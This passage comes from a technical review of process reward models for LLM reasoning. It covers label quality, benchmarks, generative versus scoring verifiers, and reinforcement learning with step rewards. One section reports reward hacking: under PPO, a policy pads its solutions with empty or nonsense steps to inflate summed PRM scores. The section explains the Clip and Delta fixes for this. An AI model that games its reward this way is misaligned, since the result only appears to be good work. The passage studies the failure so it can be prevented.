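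The Qwen team attributes this drift towards outcome scoring to developers optimising their PRMs for best-of-N results. That is plausible, but the team didn't train any PRMs to test it, and the labels alone could produce the same pattern. Once a solution has stated a wrong answer, its chance of success is zero, and no earlier step can have a lower one. Even a perfect success estimator would therefore put its lowest score on the final step of most wrong-answer solutions. EurusPRM gets its step scores from an ORM trained on whole-solution labels, so its behaviour isn't surprising either. However, two PRMs from another project, RLHFlow, also follow Math-Shepherd's method and weren't among those above 40%, so the labels can't fully explain the pattern.

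### Matching the aggregation rule to the labels

In principle, a solution should be scored by its last step score if the step scores estimate the chance of success, and by their product or minimum if they estimate whether each step is correct. Let Vᵢ be the policy's true chance of success after step i. If the same policy writes the next step, the average of Vᵢ₊₁ over all the steps it might write is Vᵢ. Each earlier success estimate is therefore a forecast of the later ones and adds nothing once the last one is available.

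The Qwen team reports that the last score worked significantly better than the other rules for several PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and that the opposite was true for human and judge labels. The detailed best-of-8 averages in its appendix support the first claim only in part:

| PRM | Labels | Last score, 7B policy | Product, 7B policy | Last score, 72B policy | Product, 72B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
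| Math-Shepherd's own PRM | Monte Carlo | 64.1% | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1% | 64.9% | 67.5% | 69.3% |
| Qwen base model | Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo | 65.4% | 64.3% | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Qwen base model | Human (PRM800K) | 64.7% | 64.9% | 68.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, filtered by a judge | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% | 69.9% |

The product did better for both PRMs trained on human or filtered labels. Among the three trained on plain Monte Carlo labels, the last score was clearly better only once, with the Qwen base model and the smaller policy. This may be because the argument for the last score depends on the estimate being exact. If the final estimate is noisy, the earlier ones may still contain useful information. Researchers haven't settled on the last score either. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still used the product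 for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels.

### Consensus filtering

To get better labels without human annotators, the Qwen team combined the two automatic methods through consensus filtering. They kept a solution for training only if the Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed.

An idealised calculation shows why agreement between the two methods is informative. Suppose each method gives the right verdict 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. An eight-step solution has nine possible verdicts, including "no error". Both methods are right in 36% of cases. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the eight wrong verdicts, they make the same mistake in 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 8 = 2% of cases. The filter then keeps 38% of the solutions, about 95% of them correctly labelled. In reality the mistakes overlap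 more, because a completer that repairs a wrong step and a judge that overlooks it both report no error.

Training on the filtered set gave a much better ProcessBench score than the full set of Monte Carlo labels, and about the same score as the judge's labels on all 860,000 solutions. Best-of-8 accuracy barely changed. However, *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* later found that a similar filter disproportionately removed long solutions, which left the training data unlike the test data.

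In a larger run, filtering reduced three million examples to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were substantially better on both tests afterwards. The team suggests that a soft label below 1 on a valid step blurs the line between right and wrong, and that noise in the unfiltered data had hidden this effect. The team also tried stricter hard labels, which required more of the eight completions to succeed before a step counted as right. Each increase in the threshold made the PRM worse on both tests.

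The released PRMs, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, used hard labels and consensus filtering. The team compared them with its 72-billion-parameter ORM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. The team tested the ORM on ProcessBench by scoring the solution again after each step.

| Test | Majority voting | 7B PRM | 72B PRM | 72B ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, 7B policy | 66.2% | 67.6% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| Best-of-8, 72B policy | 70.2% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 70.8% |
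| Best-of-64, 7B policy, six sets | 56.3% | 56.1% | 59.2% | 60.5% |
| ProcessBench F1 | – | 73.5 | 78.3 | 38.9 |

The 72B PRM scored twice as high as the ORM on ProcessBench, but the two were about equally good at choosing answers. The ORM's lead in the best-of-64 test comes from the 2024 AIME, where it solved 11 of 30 problems and the PRM solved seven. Without the AIME, the PRM would have been about a point ahead. On MATH500, the PRM chose correct answers to 87.8% of the problems and the ORM to 82.0%, while majority voting reached 84.2%. The PRM didn't gain much from scoring unfinished solutions. With a different 7B policy, it chose the best of eight candidates at every step and reached 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for the ORM choosing among eight finished solutions.

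On ProcessBench, the 7B PRM also did better than the judge that had filtered its data, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 61.2 when prompted to find the first error itself. This is good evidence for the filter, because the PRM learned from labels on which two labellers agreed, and each labeller was less reliable than the PRM.

### PRMBench

ProcessBench solutions contain mistakes the twelve models made on their own. For *PRMBench* (2025), Song, Su and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular faults, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a theorem that doesn't apply. The benchmark has 6,216 cases in nine categories, with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved over 92% of the modifications. The score combines an F1 for wrong steps with an F1 for right ones, and random guessing scores 50.

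People scored 83.8. The best models, o1-mini and a Gemini reasoning model, scored 68.8, although the o1-mini figure comes from a sample of 394 cases. Qwen's 72B PRM scored 68.2, while Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 47.0, which is worse than guessing. Several PRMs accepted almost every step. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, for instance, accepted 95.0% of the correct steps but caught only 13.0% of the wrong ones.

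Redundant steps were especially hard to detect, and Qwen's 72B PRM scored only 50.4 on them. The low score is partly to be expected, because a redundant step can be valid, and a model trained to judge correctness should accept it.

Song and colleagues also ran a best-of-8 test with seven PRMs and found almost no relation between the results and the PRMBench scores (Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.05). Math-Shepherd's PRM chose correctly 74.3% of the time and Qwen's 7B PRM 73.4%, although Qwen's had scored 18.5 points higher on PRMBench. This agrees with the Qwen team's warning about best-of-N, but all seven PRMs were within 2.4 points of one another, so small differences could easily have changed their order. In the Qwen team's own best-of-8 test, which used a different policy, its 7B PRM scored 3.4 points higher than Math-Shepherd's.

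### ProcessBench results since the audit

By the end of 2025, the strongest open models could usually detect whether a ProcessBench solution contained an error, but they were worse at locating it. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) scored the two abilities separately. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an F1 of 94.2 for detecting an error and 80.3 for identifying the exact step. Qwen's 72B PRM scored 87.8 and 73.2. These F1 scores use a different formula from the ones above, so the two sets aren't comparable. Wu and colleagues attribute the high detection scores to the benchmark's older solutions, which came from models that didn't reason at length and made more elementary mistakes. On their own set of 2,200 solutions from stronger models, the Qwen PRM's scores fell to 70.4 for detection and 66.0 for location.

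General models can also come close to small PRMs. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a general model not trained as a PRM. It scored 65.9 on ProcessBench with a standard prompt and 69.9 when prompted to be more critical. They then adjusted the model's internal activations at the paragraph breaks in its written review. One adjustment made it stricter, so it found more errors but also rejected more correct solutions, and another made it more lenient. The score rose to 72.3 when they chose between the two adjustments for each solution, using a quick estimate of whether the solution was right. Qwen's 7B PRM, which was trained on a large labelled dataset, had scored 73.5.

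In *GPRM* (2026), Zhang, Jiao and colleagues gave a PRM the rest of the solution, as well as its own verdicts on earlier steps, before it scored a step. This helps when a solution makes a mistake and later corrects it, since a PRM without the later steps may mark the corrected mistake as the first error. Adding the later steps reduced the share of wrongly located errors from 37.6% to 15.7% in their analysis. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 74.6 on PRMBench and 75.8 on ProcessBench. They report a 5.4-point improvement on ProcessBench over a model that scored 70.4, but another PRM in their comparison, with half as many parameters, had already reached 74.3. They didn't include Qwen's released PRMs in the comparison.

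The 72B PRM's score of 78.3 from January 2025 is therefore still higher than these 2026 results, though the model is also much larger. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise found Qwen's PRM the strongest overall in its comparison. These scores don't show how well the best general models can do, since o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 when ProcessBench first appeared.

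Harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement. Hard2Verify uses problems from recent international olympiads and the Putnam competition, and Zhou and colleagues' best score on it was 51.1, with a 20-billion-parameter verifier. The verifiers in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) found around 90% of the wrong steps in the same benchmark, but that figure doesn't count false alarms. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scored models on whether they correctly judged advanced proofs as valid or invalid. A second, stricter measure also required their reasons and the location of the error to match the experts' annotations. GPT-5.5 scored 76.0 on the first measure and 64.9 on the second, where the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1. On the stricter measure, gpt-oss-120b accepted more than 95% of the valid proofs but correctly faulted only 32% of the invalid ones.

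## Four kinds of verifier compared across fourteen domains

The Qwen audit covered mathematics and, with few exceptions, PRMs that output their scores directly. In October 2025, *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* widened the comparison to subjects such as law, history and medicine, and to generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. The team trained four kinds of verifier from the same base models. Two output their scores directly: a scoring ORM and a scoring PRM, with the PRM's scores combined by the minimum rule. The other two are generative:

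- A generative ORM writes a review of the whole solution that ends in "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at that point.
- A generative PRM writes a review with a verdict on each step, stops at the first wrong one, and then gives an overall "Yes" or "No", which becomes a score in the same way.

The generative ORM also works through the solution step by step, because it is prompted to, but it doesn't have to give a separate verdict on each step. It can therefore identify a mistake, find that a later line corrects it, and still output "Yes".

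### Training data and tests

For mathematics, the team trained verifiers with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on PRM800K. The ORMs' training label for a solution was positive only if the human annotators had accepted every step, so the ORMs and PRMs shared the same standard for a good solution but differed in how detailed their labels were. Each verifier then chose among 16 solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated for each GSM8K and MATH problem.

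The wider comparison used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option multiple-choice questions. Its 14 domains are law, psychology, chemistry, biology, physics, history, economics, mathematics, business, philosophy, health, engineering, computer science and "other". The training set had 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions, and the test set had 2,063 questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the training solutions, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer, marked the first bad step in each. Its instructions also counted a step as bad if it was off-topic, was hard to verify or led to a dead end, so the labels measure more than correctness.

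The main base model for the MMLU-Pro verifiers was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. To train the generative verifiers, the team had QwQ-32B write reviews and kept those that matched the labels. A review for the ORM only needed the right overall verdict, while a review for the PRM had to match every step label up to the first mistake. At test time, each generative verifier wrote ten reviews per solution, and the team averaged the scores.

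### Where each kind won

In mathematics, the scoring PRM chose solutions better than the scoring ORM, consistent with the 2023 results. The 1.5-billion-parameter scoring ORM did worse than majority voting. Both generative verifiers did better than both scoring ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

Across all 14 domains, the scoring PRM no longer led the other verifiers. The table gives the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions answered correctly when each verifier chose among 16 solutions.

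| Generator | Majority voting | Scoring ORM | Scoring PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

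The generative ORM beat the next best verifier by 2.0 to 5.0 points with every generator, and it wasn't notably worse than the others in any domain. The two scoring models were never more than 0.8 points apart. With the strongest generator, they barely improved on majority voting, while the generative ORM gained 4.0 points.

The generative PRM's average matches those of the scoring models, and it beat both of them with Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, so the team's description of it as "not competitive" is too harsh. It was weaker with few samples. When choosing between two solutions, it trailed the scoring PRM with all five generators, by 1.1 points on average. It also took about 60 times as long per solution as either scoring model, and the generative ORM took about 110 times as long. The comparison doesn't show how much the same computation would have raised accuracy if the team had used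 it for more samples.

The team also tested the MMLU-Pro verifiers on other benchmarks without retraining them. The generative ORM was again the best on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, both generative verifiers clearly beat both scoring verifiers. The generative verifiers also depended less on varied training data. When the team trained each verifier on a single domain, the scoring verifiers became much worse at choosing answers in that domain, while the generative ones lost little or improved.

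### Noisy step labels

The team attributes the PRMs' results partly to errors in the automatic step labels. In a separate test, they flipped some of PRM800K's human labels at random. The scoring PRM became much worse at judging GSM8K solutions, while the generative PRM was more robust.

To test the effect of label noise more directly, the team had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the MMLU-Pro steps, which replaced about 60% of the labels. With Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, the scoring PRM gained 1.0 point at best-of-16. It was then 1.2 points ahead of the scoring ORM but still 3.5 behind the generative ORM. If the new labels were better, label noise could explain why the scoring PRM had lost its small lead over the scoring ORM.

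Another problem for the generative PRM was that the filter on its training reviews removed long solutions. If a review agrees with each step label 95% of the time, it matches all the labels of a five-step solution 77% of the time, but those of a 20-step solution only 36% of the time. The PRM's filter kept 28% of reviews overall and 13.5% in engineering, while the ORM's kept 51% overall. The generative PRM tended to gain less over majority voting in domains where solution length shifted more (a correlation of −0.63). However, a looser filter that kept 45.5% of the reviews raised best-of-16 accuracy by only 0.6 points, and relabelling had about the same effect. Neither change closed much of the 5.8-point gap between the two generative verifiers.

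### Solutions that correct themselves

Models that reason at length often make a mistake and then correct it. PRMs have trouble with this because their training data usually stop at the first wrong step, so they never learn how to score a good step after a bad one. Suppose a solution makes a mistake in its third step and corrects it in the fourth, and the PRM scores the steps 0.95, 0.90, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95. The minimum score is still 0.05, even though the final argument doesn't depend on the mistake.

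To test this, the team took the 521 ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. The PRMs often rejected them, and PRMs built on the larger base model did so more often. The ORMs did better and improved with size. Their performance dropped sharply when the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so they weren't simply recognising memorised answers.

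The team treats these solutions as recoveries from error, whereas the Qwen team counted a PRM as successful when it found the wrong step in them. ProcessBench's labels don't show whether a solution corrected its mistake or reached the right answer by luck. A verifier could therefore get a perfect score on the new test by accepting everything, and a perfect judge of step correctness could fail every case. The larger PRMs may have done worse simply because they were better at finding mistakes.

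Scoring a solution by its last step would ignore a mistake that the solution had already repaired. On MMLU-Pro, however, this did worse than using the minimum step score with all five generators, by 0.6 to 1.7 points. This doesn't rule out repaired mistakes as the explanation, because a PRM trained on solutions only up to their first mistake may score later steps unreliably.

### False alarms in long solutions

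A PRM can be wrong at every step. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another. The probability that it flags no steps in a fully correct solution is then 0.98¹⁰ = 82% for 10 steps and 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13% for 100. To keep that probability at 82% for 100 steps, the PRM could wrongly flag only 0.2% of correct steps.

False alarms do less harm to best-of-N selection when all the samples are equally long, because they lower the scores of right and wrong solutions alike. When lengths vary, a long correct solution can lose to a short wrong one, because the lowest of 100 noisy step scores tends to be lower than the lowest of 10.

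*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* includes a theorem about this effect. It assumes that a PRM multiplies its step scores, so the error in the logarithm of the total is a sum of T step errors. Let σ² be a lower limit on the average variance of those errors, k the distance in steps over which they can be correlated, and −ρ the most negative covariance allowed. Then

E[(log-error)²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)·T

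If the step errors are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical error in the logarithm of the total score is 0.32 after 10 steps and 1.0 after 100. An error of 1.0 means the total score is wrong by a factor of 2.7.

For an ORM, the corresponding theorem gives a limit that doesn't depend on T, but it assumes that the variance of the ORM's error stays bounded however long the solution is. An ORM could well become less reliable on longer solutions, so the theorem doesn't show that ORMs handle length better.

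The measurements are better evidence. As MMLU-Pro solutions got longer, both PRMs became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and declined much more steeply than the ORMs. The link between solution length and best-of-16 accuracy is less clear. Across the 14 domains, the correlation between average solution length and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the scoring PRM, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the two ORMs. Only the generative PRM's correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, which with 14 points requires a correlation beyond about ±0.53.

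### Generative PRMs in mathematics

The evidence for step verdicts is stronger in mathematics, where several teams have trained generative PRMs that clearly beat scoring ones. Voting over written verdicts came from work on generative ORMs. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters selected better answers to GSM8K problems as they generated more reviews of each solution.

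Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to individual steps in *Process Reward Models That Think*. They had QwQ-32B-Preview review solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 reviews that matched the human labels on every step and weren't too long. These covered about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the dataset. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on them produced ThinkPRM. The training mostly taught the model to complete its reviews. Without it, the same base models often got stuck repeating themselves, tried to solve the problem themselves or ran out of tokens before giving a verdict.

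ThinkPRM beat a scoring PRM built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 step labels, by up to 8 points on ProcessBench and about 5 points in beam search on 100 MATH problems. It also led by 8 points on graduate-level physics questions and 4.5 points on programming problems, though neither model was trained on those subjects. These tests are small, and the physics lead is about seven of 86 questions.

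Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained GenPRM, a verifier that writes an analysis of each step, then writes and runs a short program to check it. To label the training steps, they used Monte Carlo completions to compare the success rate after each step with the rate before it, and counted the step as good if the ratio was at least 0.8. If the rate falls from 75% to 50%, the ratio is 0.67 and the step counts as bad, whereas it would count as good under ordinary hard labeling. They then applied consensus filtering with QwQ-32B as the judge, which removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

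*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on about 289,000 written analyses of PRM800K steps, then used pairs of analyses, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong, to make right verdicts more likely. The table compares both generative PRMs with scoring PRMs on ProcessBench.

| PRM | Written verdicts per step | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring PRM, 7B, trained on PRM800K | None | 56.5 |
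| R-PRM, 7B | 10 | 70.4 |
| GenPRM's data without written reasoning, 7B | None | 60.0 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 1 | 75.2 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 8 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | None | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | None | 78.3 |

The most informative comparison is between the GenPRM results with one verdict and with none, because both models learned from the same data. Writing out the reasoning added 15.2 points, and voting over eight verdicts added another 5.3. Most of this gain came from the written analysis, since a version trained and tested without any code still reached 78.8 with eight verdicts. R-PRM scored 13.9 points higher than the scoring PRM trained on PRM800K. The R-PRM paper reports a gain of 11.9 because it lists the scoring PRM's average as 58.5, but that model's scores on the four problem sets average 56.5.

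The verifier votes by writing several independent reviews of a step and averaging their probabilities of "Yes" to get the step's score. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five verdicts is right 94% of the time. The gain is smaller when a model makes the same mistake in every review. Going from two analyses to four raised R-PRM's ProcessBench score from 62.8 to 67.6.

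Better error-finding again led to much smaller gains in choosing answers. R-PRM averaged 49.6% in best-of-8 selection on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 48.0% for both majority voting and Qwen's 7B PRM. R-PRM also raised many false alarms, accepting only 65.6% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench, while Qwen's 7B PRM accepted 83.0%. If those solutions had ten steps each, the false-alarm rates would be 4.1% and 1.8% per step, so the 2% in the earlier example is realistic.

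Written verdicts take many tokens to generate, while a scoring PRM generates no text. A ThinkPRM review typically takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so reviewing 16 solutions four times each takes between 64,000 and 320,000. Writing the 16 solutions takes only 8,000 if each is 500 tokens long. R-PRM writes ten analyses of every step, or 800 analyses for eight solutions of ten steps each. The main comparisons with scoring PRMs match the number of solutions but don't count the tokens used for verification.

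### What differs between the set-ups

The three papers on generative PRMs conflict less with the fourteen-domain results than their conclusions suggest. They compare generative PRMs mainly with scoring PRMs, majority voting and untrained judges, which shows the value of written reasoning. None of them includes a generative ORM trained on the same solutions, so they don't show that a verdict on every step is better than one verdict at the end. The fourteen-domain study made that comparison in mathematics, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead.

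ThinkPRM does provide some evidence that step labels help. Khalifa and colleagues trained one version on 65,000 reviews that matched every step label and another on 128,000 reviews whose last step verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. The first did much better in beam search, with about half the data. But beam search depends on judging unfinished solutions, which a generative ORM doesn't have to do when it chooses among finished ones. Step labels may therefore be worth collecting when a verifier guides a search, even if they add little to best-of-N.

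The type of test question also affects the comparison. Random guessing on a ten-option question has an 81% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Multiple-choice tests are therefore likely to produce many right answers with poor reasoning, which favours a verifier that predicts whether the answer is right over one that penalises bad steps. The first version of *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* acknowledges that its findings may not extend to open-ended writing, where there is no fixed answer to check.

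Outside mathematics, the best-known positive result for step scoring comes from *VersaPRM*, a scoring PRM trained on synthetic reasoning from many subjects. Its developers found that existing PRMs did poorly outside mathematics and that theirs improved results across MMLU-Pro's domains, including law. The fourteen-domain study trained its own scoring PRM on VersaPRM's solutions and step labels, and this PRM also beat majority voting with every generator, by 0.6 to 12.0 points. But a scoring ORM trained on the same solutions did just as well. So VersaPRM's gains are good evidence that training on many subjects helps, but weaker evidence that scoring steps does.

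Results on how well PRMs transfer to new subjects are mixed. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that PRMs trained on mathematics did about as well on programming as PRMs made for it, but Khalifa and colleagues found that scoring PRMs did poorly on programming. *ContextPRM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make transfer easier by training a PRM to judge whether each step follows coherently from the previous ones, so that it relies less on knowledge of the subject.

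### Models that write long reasoning

The fourteen-domain study is only indirect evidence about models that reason for thousands of tokens. In its analysis by length, the longest group included solutions with as few as 14 steps and went up to 162. GPRM addresses one weakness of PRMs on long reasoning by reading ahead before it scores a step.

Length also causes problems for outcome labels. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) reports that the first error can occur almost anywhere in a long chain of reasoning, which makes a single reward at the end less useful for training a policy. A verifier that judges the whole solution may thus be better for selecting an answer, while step scores could still help assign credit during training. The general view is still that PRMs are better. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), for example, describes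 them as more effective than ORMs, particularly in mathematics. A fairer test for long reasoning would need to compare a generative ORM and PRM trained on the same solutions, using human labels that separate repaired mistakes from those that still affect the answer.

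## Reinforcement learning on summed step scores: padding and its repairs

When a PRM only selects among finished solutions, each of its mistakes affects one answer, but in reinforcement learning, outputs that it wrongly gives a high reward become more common in the next batch. Math-Shepherd reported accuracy gains from step rewards in early PPO runs, but it compared the PRM only with an ORM, not with a plain answer check. In two later experiments that did make that comparison, adding up the step scores in the usual way ruined the policy, and a different formula repaired most of the damage.

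### Step scores on top of an answer check

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, with PPO on mathematics problems in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. In one run, the reward came only from an answer check. Other runs added either an ORM's score for the whole solution or a PRM's score for every step. Both reward models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The PRM was trained on hard Monte Carlo labels, made by Math-Shepherd's method with eight completions per step.

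The table gives accuracy on MATH's 5,000 test problems. Greedy decoding always picks the policy's most likely next token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Most runs lasted five epochs (passes through the training problems), but two did so badly in the later epochs that the researchers reported earlier results as well or instead.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
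|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Answer check | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Answer check and ORM | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Answer check and PRM, after 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Answer check and normalised PRM, after 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Answer check and normalised PRM, after 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Answer check and PRM with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Answer check and PRM with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
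| Answer check and PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The ORM added nothing, which makes sense because it estimates whether the answer is right, and the answer check already determines that. With the PRM, the policy solved fewer than half as many problems after one epoch as it had before training.

The policy's solutions had become long lists of tiny steps. One problem asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The policy opened with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which contained no mathematics but each scored at least 0.96. Much later steps consisted of a single symbol or a word such as "ready", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The step scores summed to 146.42. Since no step can score above 1, the solution must have had at least 147 steps.

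Gao and colleagues conclude that the PRM couldn't recognise meaningless repetition as poor. Their example supports only part of this, since the PRM gave the vague openings high scores but the later nonsense low ones. The nonsense still raised the summed reward, because even a score of 0.12 adds to the total.

### Why length pays

Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Padding it with ten empty steps that each score 0.9 raises the sum from 3.5 to 12.5.

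The answer check is too weak to prevent padding. In these runs, a right answer added 5 to the unweighted sum of the step scores. The honest solution gets 8.5 if its answer is right, but the padded one gets 12.5 even if its answer is wrong, and six empty steps would have been enough to put it ahead. Summing also lets a few high-scoring steps compensate for an incorrect one, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as a structural bias.

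An empty step in a promising solution can correctly receive a high score, because it leaves the chance of success unchanged. The blank lines in the PaLM 2 beam searches were steps of this kind. Beam search merely did not rule them out, whereas a summed reward increases with each one.

Several obvious corrections don't work:

- Dividing the sum by the number of steps gives 0.875 for the honest solution and 0.893 for the padded one. Padding still wins, because the empty steps score above the solution's average.
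- Subtracting a fixed penalty per step works only if the penalty exceeds the score of an empty step. At 0.5 per step, the totals are 1.5 and 5.5. A penalty above 0.9 would make every honest step in the example a loss as well.
- Normalising the scores within a group, as *DeepSeekMath* did, makes the average step worth zero, but half-decent filler is better than average. If the group consists of these two solutions, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.35 and a score of 0.8 becomes −2.83. The honest solution then totals −1.77 and the padded one +1.77.

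In the experiment, normalisation delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Greedy accuracy was close to that of the answer-check run after two epochs, then fell sharply from the third epoch onward.

Gao and colleagues also checked the formulas without training. They took a sound solution and padded it with nonsense such as "Step done.", with copies of a middle step, or with copies of the last sentence. Under the plain sum and the per-step penalty, solutions padded with nonsense or copies of a middle step scored much higher than the original. With enough copies of the last sentence, the padded solution also outscored the original under length normalisation.

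### Clip and Delta

The first repair, Clip, makes it impossible for a step to earn anything. With a threshold η, the reward for a step is

min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.7, every step in the example gets 0, so the padded and unpadded solutions both total 0. A single-word step scored at 0.12 gets −0.58, so nonsense now lowers the total if the PRM gives it a low score. Fluent filler scored at 0.9 gets 0, so it neither raises nor lowers the total.

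Clip discards all differences between steps that score above the threshold, so the PRM serves only as an error detector and every positive reward has to come from the answer check. Without that check, a policy could reach the maximum reward of 0 by writing no steps that score below the threshold.

The second repair, Delta, keeps the positive scores but makes them cancel. If a solution has K steps with scores s(1) to s(K), the rewards are

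- s(k) − s(k + 1) for each step before step K − 1
- s(K − 1) for step K − 1
- 0 for the last step, which the answer check covers.

PPO works with the sum of rewards from a given step to the end. For any step k before the last, nearly everything in that sum cancels:

[s(k) − s(k + 1)] + [s(k + 1) − s(k + 2)] + … + [s(K − 2) − s(K − 1)] + s(K − 1) = s(k)

This sum telescopes to the score of the first step. In the honest solution, the four rewards are 0.1, −0.1, 0.9 and 0, which add up to 0.9. In the padded solution, they are 0.1, −0.1, ten zeros, 0.9 and 0, which also add up to 0.9. The total can't exceed 1, however many steps the policy adds.

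Even with the total bounded, Delta on its own still slightly favours padding. Suppose the policy has written three useful steps. If the next step is its last, the step rewards from there on sum to 0. If it writes an empty step first, they sum to 0.9, the score of the empty step. The total from the start is the same in both cases, because the longer version takes 0.9 away from step 3. But step 3 is already written, and PPO credits each token only with the rewards that come from that point on, so the loss at step 3 doesn't count against the empty step.

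Applying Clip before Delta closes this gap, because no clipped score is above 0 and so an extra step can't bring a positive return. That may be why the combination had the best greedy accuracy, although its lead over Delta alone was only 0.76 points. Training with Delta alone was also stable, so the remaining incentive to add steps was evidently weak in practice.

Delta resembles an older technique called potential-based reward shaping, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, apply to language models. Shaping gives every state a potential Φ and adds a reward for each change in it. Without discounting of later rewards, a step earns

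Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

The theory guarantees that a policy that is optimal with these extra rewards is also optimal without them. The rewards again telescope. If the potential at the end is fixed at 0, the rewards from step k onwards add up to −Φ(before step k), which the policy can no longer influence. Delta instead subtracts the next step's score from the current step's, so its return from step k is the score of step k itself. This return favours some choices of step k over others, so the guarantee doesn't carry over, but for the same reason the policy can learn something from Delta that it doesn't learn from the answer check.

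Zhang and colleagues use a different potential, the logarithm of the estimated probability that no step so far has gone wrong. The reward for a step is then the logarithm of the probability that the step is right given the earlier ones, so it is never positive. If the scores in the example are such probabilities, the honest solution totals −0.54 and the padded one −1.59. Padding now lowers the total reward, but so does any honest step to which the PRM gives a probability below 1.

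### What the repaired scores added

The final runs covered six policies, each trained once with the answer check alone and once with clipped Delta rewards added. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| Policy | Greedy: before | Check only | Check and PRM | Sampled: before | Check only | Check and PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.90 | 30.58 | 31.44 | 16.79 | 27.05 | 28.20 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 69.98 | 70.26 | 70.94 | 64.51 | 66.29 | 68.13 |
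| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.00 | 76.34 | 76.78 | 72.05 | 74.22 | 74.63 |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.54 | 60.14 | 60.54 | 48.27 | 56.39 | 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 75.30 | 76.42 | 76.00 | 72.09 | 73.12 | 74.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.30 | 83.16 | 83.38 | 52.76 | 79.95 | 81.22 |

With greedy decoding, the step scores changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points, with an average gain of 0.4. The sampling result is more convincing because all six policies improved, by 1.2 points on average. The largest number in the table, the 28-point rise for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is little evidence of better mathematical ability, since the original model tended to produce strange characters when sampled.

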